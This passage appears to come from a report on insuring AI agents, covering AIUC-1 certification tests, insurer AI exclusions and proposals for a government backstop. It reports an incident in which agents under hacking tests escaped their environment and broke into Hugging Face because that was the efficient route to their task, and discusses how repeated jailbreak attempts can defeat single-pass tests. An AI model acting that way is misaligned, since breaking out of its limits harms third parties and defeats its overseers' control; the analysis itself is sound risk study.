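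Published claims about the tests are mostly about their size. The auditor Schellman mentions thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, and AI Era's *AIUC-1*, a secondary source, repeats a claim of more than 2,000 scenarios for the software company UiPath. Neither gives a success rate. A large number of scenarios shows that the test covers many situations, but not how well the agent would resist repeated attempts. If an agent fails 1% of single attempts in every scenario, testers who try each of 2,000 scenarios once would see about 20 failures and might well pass it. But an attacker who made 100 attempts at any one scenario would probably succeed.

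The order of the steps also affects what a pass means. According to Schellman, AIUC first helps the company fix gaps in its controls, then runs the technical tests, and the auditor does the full audit last. This is a sensible way to make agents safer. But if the company faces the same scenarios every quarter, they become a fixed attack set, so the tests would be much more informative if AIUC wrote new attacks each time.

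Fin, which sells customer-service agents, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate lasts 12 months. With tests every three months, a jailbreak posted the day after one test could work for almost three months before the next. AIUC-1 partly addresses this by requiring companies to monitor for attacks. To assess whether a system would help with hacking or weapons of mass destruction, AIUC-1 relies mainly on the model developer's own test results.

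AIUC-1 may do more to limit attacks than to measure them. Companies should restrict repeated queries, cap the value and number of an agent's transactions, and log every use of its tools. With these controls, an attacker needs more accounts or more time and can take less. An underwriter could use a $200 refund cap in the formula above, but a passing result that doesn't specify the attacker provides no number to use.

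It isn't clear how much the certificate affects cover. In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became the first company with insurance backed by AIUC-1, according to the website AgentCertified. The site presents the policy as proof that an insurer will price an audited agent, but doesn't give the price. The policy is evidence that one insurer agreed to do so, but not that the price was right.

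Critics also object that the same company certifies AI agents and arranges their insurance. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by the AI security vendor Mindgard, reports that AIUC earns commission on policies that a partner insurer underwrites. A firm paid by commission has less reason to test strictly than an insurer that pays the claims itself. Fire insurers had a similar problem with insurance agents who kept their commission after the building burned. The partner insurer still has money at stake and can demand stricter tests, and outside auditors provide another check.

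AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest and tells the Financial Stability Board that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgment. It recommends that financial firms using high-risk AI keep records of test methods, test conditions, acceptance criteria, limitations and results. If AIUC published the same details for its own certificates, buyers could fill in most of the gaps in the table.

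### After the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, this was not a malfunction, because breaking in was the most efficient way to complete the assigned task. The commentary's main question is whether a loss from an agent's autonomous activity counts as an insured event under existing policy wordings.

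Insurance coverage may differ for the two companies. For a victim like Hugging Face, an outsider got in without permission, which is what cyber policies were written for. For a developer like OpenAI, the loss would be its legal liability for what its own system did without anyone deciding to attack, which is more like an industrial accident.

The documented changes in insurance since then are modest. Mondaq reports that insurers are beginning to distinguish AI that people supervise from AI that acts with little or no oversight. The commentary suggests that they ask clients to name a person accountable for each autonomous system and explain how they keep agents out of off-limits systems and find AI tools that employees use without approval. The Wall Street Journal reports that Verisk is considering further optional exclusions, including one for AI agents.

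Brokers have resisted excluding AI from insurance policies. In an October letter to leading insurers, Nick Studer, who heads Marsh's insurance brokerage business, called such exclusions a "backward step" that would cause more disputes. Marsh plans to advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes them, though it accepts that AI agents create some new risks. Marsh represents insurance buyers, so its position is unsurprising, but insurers could lose business if clients follow its advice.

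Insurers began moving towards AI exclusions before the incidents. In November 2025 the press reported their requests to exclude AI, and Verisk's forms date from January 2026. Many commercial policies renew once a year, so changes that insurers made because of the July break-in may not reach some customers until mid-2027.

### Insurer-led standards

If governments don't set safety rules, insurers might do so through the conditions they attach to cover. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, compares this with cyber insurance, where insurers' worries helped make multi-factor authentication common. Safer systems would get lower premiums, and developers would have a reason to allow more testing. AI Central says insurers can act faster than legislators because an exclusion takes effect when a policy renews. QBE, an Australian insurer, already covers some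 fines under the EU's AI Act, but only for customers that comply with the Act's governance rules.

Riedenstein also gives the main objection. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, warns that small European companies, which mostly use AI built by others, could lose out if insurers lead. If cover becomes very expensive or disappears, they may stop using AI, while a large developer can pay for its own losses. Insurers also care only about the losses they insure, so one that excludes bodily injury by AI saves no money if the AI becomes less likely to injure people.

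Insurance can also discourage people from reporting problems. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurance could strengthen the voluntary safety agreement that leading companies signed in September 2026. An insurer might refuse to cover executives who had received an internal report of a safety problem. That would give executives a reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to prefer that nobody reported it in writing.

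### Proposals for a government backstop

The largest AI companies want far more cover than anyone sells. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that they would buy billions of dollars' worth if they could, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers that specialise in AI estimate these companies' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Those insurers benefit from high estimates, but cover would fall short even if losses were much lower. A $50 million policy would cover 0.5% of a $10 billion loss.

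Some industry officials have therefore called for a US government backstop. Their best argument is that many businesses depend on the same few models. Kevin Kalinich, the Aon executive who co-wrote the AIUC report, has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims from a failure in a widely used model. The AIUC report describes a severe event with about $100 billion in direct losses, and compares the market with terrorism insurance after 11 September. The $100 billion is a scenario, and the report gives no basis for treating it as the expected size of an AI disaster.

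*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that private insurance policies specifically for AI could reach limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. Critics of a government backstop could use this argument, because free government protection now would give insurers less reason to build that capacity, as it may have done with terrorism insurance.

A backstop for AI would also be harder to finance than the one for terrorism. The Treasury can recover terrorism payments through a small surcharge on hundreds of billions of dollars of commercial premiums. Deloitte projects that AI insurance premiums could reach up to $4.8 billion worldwide by 2032, according to Newsmax. If a government paid $80 billion after a disaster and added a 10% surcharge to all those premiums, it would need about 167 years to recover the money. Otherwise, it would have to charge businesses that never bought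 AI cover, charge the developers directly, or leave the cost with taxpayers.

Charging developers in advance would answer the objection that taxpayers were subsidising some of the world's richest companies. Lawmakers could also make AI companies buy insurance. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* (2024) recommends compulsory cover for certain uses of AI, and strict liability for some kinds of harm, under which a company has to pay even if it was not careless. Compulsory insurance would make companies bear more of the cost of their risks, but it wouldn't make insurers willing to sell it. If the market offered only $50 million of cover, a law requiring $1 billion would in effect ban the activity, while a law requiring $50 million would leave the largest losses uninsured.

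Any backstop would need a rule for deciding which losses qualify. The terrorism programme's rule depends on the attacker's intent, but an AI programme couldn't use that test if it had to cover both a faulty update to a popular model and a criminal who hijacked thousands of agents. If it covered losses involving AI instead, someone would have to establish AI's involvement after each loss. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways in which AI could cause losses to pile up across different kinds of insurance, so a rule written for a single type of policy could miss much of the loss from a disaster.
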